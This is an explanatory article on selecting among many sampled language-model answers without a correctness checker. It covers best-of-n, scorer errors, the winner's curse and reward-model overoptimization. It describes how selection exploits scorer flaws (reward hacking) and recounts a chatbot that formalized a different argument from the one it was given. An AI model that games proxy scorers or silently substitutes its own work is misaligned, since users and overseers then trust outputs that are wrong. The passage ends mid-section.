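# Choosing among many AI answers when correctness cannot be checked

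## What is the problem when no one can check the answer?

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and a random draw picks the next one. The probability of a whole answer z of T tokens is the product of these steps:

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1})

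Because of the random draw, two runs on the same question can pick different tokens early on and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give almost identical answers. At higher values, the answers vary more. Each of the n answers sampled for one question is called a candidate.

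Some questions come with a checker, a procedure that settles whether an answer is correct. The standard example is Lean, a proof assistant. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program at Lean's core accepts the proof only if every step follows. A checker makes it possible to turn extra computation into accuracy by sampling candidates until one passes. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, tested a Lean-proving model this way on 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The model solved 48 problems with 32 attempts at each, 59 with 64, and 93 with 2,048. An attempt counted only if it compiled without errors, left no gap marked as unproved, and contained the target statement word for word, which ruled out credit for proving something easier.

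Most questions have no procedure for checking whether an answer is right. A model can produce hundreds of candidate answers to a request for advice or a research plan, but the user receives only one. The selection rule is the method that turns scores, votes or arguments about the candidates into that one answer.

### Having a right answer and returning it

Suppose each candidate for a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All n candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is correct with probability

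1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.05 and n = 64, the chance that no candidate is correct is 0.95^64, or about 0.04, so at least one is correct about 96% of the time. On average, 3.2 of the 64 are correct. But someone who picks a candidate at random is still right only 5% of the time, the same as if the model had answered once.

Coverage, which papers also call pass@n, is the share of questions for which at least one of the n candidates is correct. Selection accuracy is the share for which the returned candidate is correct. Coverage minus selection accuracy is the selection gap, or, in the words of Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, the generation-verification gap. Coverage depends only on the model, the questions and n. The selection rule determines how much of it reaches the user, and no rule that returns one of the candidates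 can beat it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the relation as a product:

selection accuracy = coverage × P(the rule returns a correct candidate, given that one exists)

Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it may not improve the chance of selecting a correct answer when there is one, and may even lower it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports an experiment on geometry problems in which going from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, from 60.3% to 68.9%. The accuracy of a learned selection rule stayed at about 38%, so the gap grew from roughly 22 to 31 percentage points.

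The formula holds for a single question. For a set of questions, one has to average 1 − (1 − p)^n over their different values of p, because putting the average p into the formula overestimates coverage. Suppose the model has p = 0.1 on half the questions in a test and p = 0 on the rest. The average is again 0.05, but coverage with 64 candidates is about 50%, because more sampling doesn't help on the questions the model has no chance of solving. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the single-question curve evaluated at the average success rate is an upper bound, and that real coverage falls further below it as difficulty becomes more spread out. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve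 rates give 61%, since the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

In practice, researchers estimate coverage from one large batch of samples. If c of n samples are correct, the chance that a random subset of k samples contains at least one correct sample is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that this is the standard estimator. With it, researchers can compute a whole coverage curve from a single run of 256 samples.

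### Scorers and their errors

Without a checker, a selection rule needs another signal. This often comes from a scorer, which is anything that rates candidates without settling whether they are correct. A scorer only approximates what we want, which is the answer's true quality. Many papers call a scorer a "verifier", and some also use that word for Lean, which is a checker, so the term's meaning depends on the paper.

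A reward model is trained to give each answer a numerical score. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has chosen the better one, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The finished model can score new answers with little compute, but its scores predict which answers raters would prefer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that annotators often disagree, which makes the training signal noisy, and that reward models learn to give higher scores for incidental features such as length.

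A model judge is a language model prompted to rate an answer or compare two. It needs no further training, and the prompt can name the criteria, ask for reasons before the verdict, or ask for a plain yes or no. This makes judges easy to apply to a new kind of task. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues point to earlier findings that judges generalise poorly across contexts, are swayed by the order in which they read two answers, and favour their own output.

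Any scorer becomes an accept-or-reject test once it has a threshold, and two rates describe its errors. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. An ideal checker has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%.

Of the 64 candidates above, on average 3.2 are correct and 60.8 are wrong. A scorer that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would accept about 2.9 of the correct candidates and 6.1 of the wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted candidates is right about a third of the time. That is much better than 5%, but still far below the 96% chance that at least one candidate is correct. Because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nineteen to one, 68% of the accepted answers are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 10%.

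### What anyone can find out, and when

Whether a checker exists depends on the task. Tasks fall roughly into four groups, according to what can settle an answer and how soon.

Formal proofs are the clearest case, because a machine can check them at once. However, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that Lean's core checks only the proof and cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems written in Lean, calls a statement that fails to capture the intended problem a misformalization. Its example is Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a certain function takes infinitely many values free of (k − 2)th powers. Attempts to formalize it showed that the original wording itself lacked several conditions, such as that k must not be a power of two.

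Translation can also change the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a test in which a user gave ChatGPT-6 a wrong informal argument for a true statement and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof built on a different argument. Lean was right to accept that proof, but this did not show whether the user's argument was correct. A formal check may also cover only part of a result. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers presenting counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a proof written in Lean. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a separate build report according to which Lean accepted the central theorem, that one counterexample exists. The papers also state that there are infinitely many.

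Unit tests only partly check whether code is correct. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A correct program should pass, but a program that passes may still fail on inputs that nobody tried. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Of 11,041 patches from leading coding systems that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed stronger ones. In one case, the task required converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

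Other test suites are much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 programs that had passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found only 4 of them wrong. Its tests came from programming contests, whose organisers write them to break faulty entries, whereas the SWE-Bench tests came from developers who wanted to confirm one particular fix. So "it passes the tests" can mean close to certainty or a fair bet, depending on who wrote the tests and why. (Both figures are shares of accepted programs that turned out wrong, so neither is a false-positive rate in the sense above.)

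Informal proofs and research plans belong to a third group, in which experts judge the answer later. A referee reads the proof, or someone carries out the plan and sees what happens. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, though no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers had to check the rest. Within days, 3 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. A system that must return an answer today cannot wait for such checks, even if they are reliable.

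Some verdicts that arrive later are also decisions more than findings about correctness. Reviewers can accept a paper that is wrong or reject one that is right. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects many such verdicts: conference papers that reviewers accepted or rejected, patents that examiners granted or refused, and code changes that maintainers merged or left out.

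There may never be a clear verdict on advice or essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring by explicit criteria, says that in writing this is because quality is partly subjective and a good text must meet several requirements at once, which a right-or-wrong test cannot separate. Writing the criteria down solves only part of the problem. Spangher and colleagues tested how well written criteria predicted people's verdicts, compared with a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. They estimate that criteria could express at least 85% of the preferences people shared in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

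These groups depend more on what is being asked about an answer than on its subject. Mathematics, for example, falls into several of them. Lean can check whether a formal proof is valid, a referee judges whether an informal one is, and whether a proof is elegant may remain a matter of taste. It also matters whether a check is practical. Solvers can test engineering designs, but *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) counts engineering among the hard-to-verify fields because such tests are fragile and too resource-intensive to run on every candidate.

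### Studying selection with a hidden answer key

To test a selection rule meant for questions nobody can check, researchers use questions whose answers they already have and hide the answer key from the rule. For each question, they sample n candidates and let the rule choose one using only the question, the candidates and whatever scores or votes it relies on. They then grade the chosen candidate against the key. They also use the key to calculate coverage, and from that the selection gap.

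The method depends on the key staying hidden. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reviews experiments of this kind and finds that researchers sometimes use the key within the procedure, for example to sort questions by difficulty before deciding how many candidates each one gets. A deployed system could not do that, so the resulting score overstates what it would achieve. Researchers can also use a small part of the key deliberately and openly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave their method the labels for 1% of the questions, to estimate things like how often the model is right overall, and withheld the rest.

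Questions with answer keys tend to have short, definite answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Applying results from them to research plans or advice assumes that scorers make similar errors on both, and researchers cannot use the hidden key to test that assumption.

Researchers have applied this method to several families of selection rules. Best-of-n returns the candidate that a scorer, typically a reward model, rates highest. Self-consistency returns the most common final answer among the samples. Confidence-based rules use the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens to select candidates it generated with less uncertainty. With model judges, a language model grades the candidates or compares them in pairs. Ensemble rules combine several weak scorers, in the hope that their errors differ. In debate, models argue for rival answers, and a human or machine judge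 reads the arguments and decides.

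## Why does picking the top score magnify the scorer's mistakes?

Best-of-n, the simplest way to use a scorer, samples n candidates, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or squeezing them all onto a scale from 0 to 1 without reordering them, doesn't change it.

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it returns high-scoring answers more often than the model would on its own. Researchers measure how far this new distribution of answers is from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each returned answer has one probability under best-of-n and another under the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the returned answers, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat if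 the logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n this takes only a few lines to work out. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and any of the n samples could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is

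log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 100 this is about 3.6 nats, so a typical returned answer is about 37 (e^3.6) times as likely as under the original model. At n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats.

The derivation assumes that the model practically never gives the same answer twice. Several earlier papers used the formula as if it were always exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, the model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the higher-scoring answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

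The formula for the KL divergence depends on n but not on the scorer. A scorer that assigned every possible answer an arbitrary fixed number would move the distribution as far as an excellent one. So the KL divergence measures how strongly we are selecting, and whether the selection helps depends on the scorer's errors.

### The winner's curse

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error:

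score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0. Quality has standard deviation 1, and error has standard deviation σ. Their sum, the score, has standard deviation √(1 + σ²). This scorer is unbiased, since it overrates and underrates candidates equally often.

Write m for the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that m is at most √(2 log n) and approaches this value for large n. At n = 100 the bound is 3.0 and the actual value is about 2.5. The winner's expected score is therefore

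m · √(1 + σ²).

To find how much of this is quality, we need the average quality of candidates with a given score. For normal distributions, quality's share of the score equals its share of the variance, 1/(1 + σ²). The winner's expected quality is therefore

m / √(1 + σ²).

If error and quality vary equally (σ = 1), the winner of 100 candidates scores about 3.5, half from quality and half from error. The errors average out to zero across all 100 candidates, but a candidate with a large positive error is more likely to win. This is called the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to an auction in which each bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bidder has typically overestimated the value and so overpays.

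If the error is three times as spread out as quality (σ = 3), the winner scores 7.9, but its quality is only 0.8. The table gives the same calculation for three values of n.

| n | Quality with a perfect scorer | Score, σ = 1 | Quality, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 3 | Quality, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

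With the noisier scorer, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises the winner's score by more than 5 units and its quality by about half a unit. Someone who knew σ could shrink the scores to estimate the winner's quality without the inflation, but the candidates would stay in the same order, so the same one would win.

Still, the winner's quality never falls as n grows in this model, because a larger n gives a larger m and the winner's quality is always a fixed share of its score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n never gets worse with more candidates, whatever the distribution of quality, if the error is independent of quality and the logarithm of the error's density is concave (never curving upward), as it is for normal errors. For these scorers, the winner's curse makes the score misleading and the gains small, but extra candidates don't lower the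 winner's quality.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

In practice, the true quality of the selected answer can fall while its score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization and fits curves to it.

To see what has to go wrong, rank all the answers a model might give to a question by score, and let g(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where u = 0 is the lowest score and u = 1 the highest. The expected quality of the best-of-n answer is then

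∫₀¹ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues show that quality can fall with n only if g itself decreases somewhere, and that the curve of quality against n changes direction no more often than g does. It therefore matters whether the very highest scores go to worse answers than other high scores do, which can happen in several ways.

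The scorer's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus the scorer's error, and it scores 8. Its quality and error could both be 4, or its quality could be 0 and its error 8. If both follow standard normal distributions, the first combination is about nine million times as likely as the second, because two fairly unusual values are far more likely than one extreme value. Now suppose quality is still normal but the error follows a power law, so that an error twice as large is only 16 times rarer. Then the second combination is about 190 times as likely as the first, so an extreme score is probably due to an extreme error rather than high quality.

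*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when only answers scoring above a threshold are accepted and the threshold rises without limit. If the scorer's error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the average of unselected answers. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

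Gui and colleagues find a similar division for best-of-n when quality has a maximum. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality approaches that maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then sinks back to the average. They simulated the heavy-tailed case with up to 512 candidates, drawing errors from Student's t-distributions with tails of different heaviness. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked and then fell at every level of correlation between score and quality that they tried. With the lightest, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall.

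To see whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for one model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none with scores large enough to matter. These results are only indirect evidence about errors, since they measure scores, but they suggest that heavy tails are not the usual reason for overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the error depends on quality.

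### Errors that depend on quality

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a simple case of this. Answers are either correct or wrong, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution of its own. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. For large n, the highest score in a group is roughly

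mean + standard deviation · √(2 log n).

A higher mean gives the correct answers a fixed head start. A larger standard deviation gives the wrong answers an advantage that grows with n. So if wrong answers have more spread-out scores, they eventually win almost every time, even if their average score is lower and no error is heavy-tailed. Setting the two expressions equal gives the approximate n at which the wrong answers catch up:

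n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For example, suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, the wrong answers catch up at about 260 candidates. Lowering that standard deviation slightly, to 1.2, raises the number to about 270,000. Few people would ever sample that many, so they might never notice the problem.

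Yano and colleagues examined scores for mathematics and programming answers, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Across most of the reward models they tried, correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, so a wrong answer can still get the top score.

Picking the top score can even be worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove that this happens when the scorer's errors are normally distributed and most spread out for the worst answers. The highest scores then go to bad answers that the scorer greatly overrated. They also checked a public set of answers with known correctness, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. All 6 were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.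 With the reward model Starling-7B, going from 1 candidate to 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

The two papers give rather different impressions of how common the problem is, but they are compatible. Gui and colleagues had only 32 answers per question, and the pattern that Yano and colleagues found may do harm only with many more answers. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict the failures from the spread of the top scores, without knowing which answers were correct. This worked badly because the failures depend on which answers get the high scores, and the distribution of scores alone does not show that.

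### A rare flaw

A scorer can also have a specific blind spot. Suppose that one candidate in 200 is wrong but has some feature that makes the scorer rate it above everything else. Whenever at least one of these flawed candidates is in the sample, it wins. The probability of this is

1 − (199/200)^n,

which is 5% at n = 10, 39% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 1,000.

Suppose also that the model is right 5% of the time, and that apart from this flaw the scorer is perfect, always rating correct answers above wrong ones. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer if the sample contains a correct candidate and no flawed one:

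| n | Coverage | A flawed candidate wins | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 47 | 91% | 21% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 0.7% |

Accuracy peaks at 47 candidates and then falls sharply. At n = 1,000, the sample contains about 50 correct candidates, but best-of-n almost never returns one. Picking a candidate at random would be right 5% of the time.

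Given one correct and one wrong answer, this scorer rates the correct one higher 99.5% of the time. Benchmarks for reward models typically consist of such comparisons, so they would barely reveal the flaw. Best-of-n, however, always selects the answer with the highest score. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results can differ by at most n·δ times the range of quality. A flaw that affects one candidate in 200 therefore has almost no effect at n = 5 but can dominate the results when n is a few hundred.

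### The ceiling on sampling until a test accepts

One can sample until a test accepts a candidate, instead of fixing n. With a real checker, such as Lean, this works as long as the model has some chance of success. If the test is fallible, accuracy has a limit that more sampling cannot raise.

Let p be the probability that a single candidate is correct, and write TPR and FPR for the test's true-positive and false-positive rates. One draw produces an accepted correct answer with probability p·TPR and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The procedure returns the first accepted answer, so it is right with probability

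accuracy = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

The number of draws does not appear in the formula. More draws make it more likely that an answer will pass, but one that passes on the thousandth draw is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. For the scorer in the earlier example, with p = 0.05, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the accuracy is 32%.

It is easier to see what would help if we write this as odds:

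odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) · TPR/FPR

In the example, the odds are 1/19 · 9, or 9 to 19. Accepting every correct answer, so that TPR = 1, would raise the accuracy only to about 34%. To reach 90% with the original TPR, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. A better model would also help, since the original test would give 90% accuracy if p were 0.5.

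Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers later wrote much larger test suites, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues accepted or rejected programs using only the original tests, and treated the larger suites as the true measure of correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

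The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. As a result, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited sampling. The formula predicts much of this pattern. A weaker model has a lower p, so even if the tests catch the same share of every model's wrong programs, a larger share of the weaker model's accepted programs will be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that weaker models have less real understanding of the tasks, which may also be true.

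They also asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does damage. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, an accepted wrong program as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no accepted program as 0. With a loss of 4, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even when they treated computation as free. When the loss was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

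This happens even though each draw is independent of the ones before it, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. On easy tasks, 87% of programs are correct, and on hard ones 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. Easy tasks usually end at the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. Initially, 42% of the tasks are hard. If the easy and hard tasks follow these figures exactly, the first program fails the tests on 33.1% of all tasks (27.4% hard and 5.7% easy), so 83% of the tasks that need a second attempt are hard. On a hard task, another attempt does more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong program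 is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

The study covers only short programs, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured rates will not carry over to current systems. The best number of attempts also varied a lot. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with further attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong program caused little loss. The ceiling, however, applies to any model and any test that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

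### Why results at small n do not predict results at large n

The formula assumes a test with fixed error rates. If a scorer gives numbers, we can raise the threshold for acceptance, which lets through fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that nearly everything fails, and ends where everything passes.

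Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use this curve to work out the ceiling for both methods. As the threshold rises, the ratio TPR/FPR approaches the slope s of the curve at the origin. This slope is how many times more common the very highest scores are among correct answers than among wrong ones. The accuracy approaches

p·s / (p·s + 1 − p),

and they prove that best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. With p = 0.05, a slope of 9 again gives 32%, and a slope of 171 gives 90%. If some correct answers score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%. In the rare-flaw example the slope is zero, because the very highest scores all belong to wrong answers, and so the limit is zero too.

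They also prove that for a single question, best-of-n can get worse with more candidates only if the ROC curve is not concave. On a concave curve, a stricter threshold never lowers the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted.

The gain from the first extra candidate depends on something else. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

where A is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. This is an average over all scores, while the limit depends only on the very top. The scorer with the rare flaw has A = 0.995, so at n = 2 it does almost as well as a perfect scorer. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Take any scorer whose limit is below 100%, and any n. There are other scorers whose results are almost identical up to that n, but whose accuracy then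 goes to zero, or to 100%.

The theory was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a harder set. Qwen and Llama models wrote the answers and scored them from 0 to 10. For a few individual questions, ROC curves estimated from 1,000 sampled answers per question closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n was almost equally accurate with different scorers up to n = 3, and then the results diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a small and a large Qwen model were equally good scorers when there were few candidates, but a gap opened as the number grew.

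A trial with 10 candidates per question therefore provides little evidence about what will happen with 1,000. To find out, someone has to grade answers from the top 0.1% of scores, and those grades are hard to get on questions without a checker.

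## What happens to quality as more candidates are drawn?

OpenAI researchers saw a decline of this kind early on. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems. The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked them right or wrong by the final answer, and trained a second model, the scorer, to predict the mark. On new problems, the top-scoring of 100 solutions was correct slightly more often than a single solution from a model with 175 billion parameters.

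Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then started to fall. They suggest that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. A large solver with a small scorer also did much better than a small solver with a large scorer, which they took as a sign that the scorer often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work. One remedy was to choose the final answer by a vote among several of the top-scoring solutions. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

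### Coverage rises and selection levels off

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 candidates per problem. On 128 competition problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000, or all but two of the problems. They tried three ways of selecting an answer: self-consistency (plain voting), best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the rule that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, about one extra problem, so its selection gap grew from 42 to 57 percentage points.

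All three rules levelled off at around 100 candidates. For plain voting this is easy to understand, since a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common. The coverage curves often followed a simple formula,

log(coverage) ≈ a·n^b,

with a and b fitted separately for each model and task (both are negative when coverage rises with n). Where tests could pick out the working answers, the extra coverage was useful. On SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by the tests.

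More recent results vary a lot by task. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano solves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, and that for 79.0% of the tasks, at least one of eight attempts is correct. A selection rule in which models criticise and compare the patches reaches 76.4%, about four fifths of the possible gain. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on finding the right place to click on a screen. Eight samples raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single temperature-zero answer, but choosing the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points, because correct points were often rare among the samples. Eight candidates are too few to show whether accuracy under either rule would level off or decline as more are drawn.

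Levelling off also seems to be more common than a fall, at least on mathematics with recent reward models. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline. A clear decline appeared only when they gave the reward models the answers without the questions. Accuracy with one reward model on MATH-500 then peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. But when they kept the usual chat format and only masked the question, the decline was no longer significant, so the unusual format may have been part of the cause.

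### A large reward model in place of people

Mathematics problems have answer keys, but for a request such as "explain this contract", people would have to rate the selected answers at every n, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) replaces the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores it treats as true quality. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and researchers train smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model then grades it. Because this grading needs no human raters, researchers can measure how quality changes across the whole range of n.

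Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They produced 100,000 labelled pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. For best-of-n, the results fitted

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence for best-of-n, and an unselected answer scores 0 on average. The coefficient α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence.

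Since the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the fall is slow if we count candidates. Suppose the peak is at n = 100. The formula then gives these gains:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |

Drawing about 5 million candidates would erase the whole gain. Ten candidates already give most of it, so stopping too early loses little in this example.

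Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, where it still predicted the gold scores well. But it is a fitted curve that falls without limit as n grows, so it can't hold for every n if quality has a lowest possible value. The researchers think gold scores fall short of proxy scores partly because of the winner's curse. They expect the downturn in gold scores to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer improves answers.

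Larger proxies allowed more selection before quality fell, because β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as their parameter count grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 of them, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, unlike using four times as much data. When the model writing the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, selection improved the answers less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

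A similar rise and fall occurs when developers train a model against a scorer instead of selecting among its answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an experiment on medical questions in which the scorer used written criteria. The gold score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### How much selection the preference data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the original model that we allow. The best achievable gain in quality then grows roughly in proportion to

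√min(log M, K).

If K is the smaller of the two, selecting harder helps. Once log M is the smaller, only more data can raise the limit.

The law comes from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. A selection rule uses the M comparisons to pick a suitable answer. Two separate arguments give upper limits on how much better than average that answer can be.

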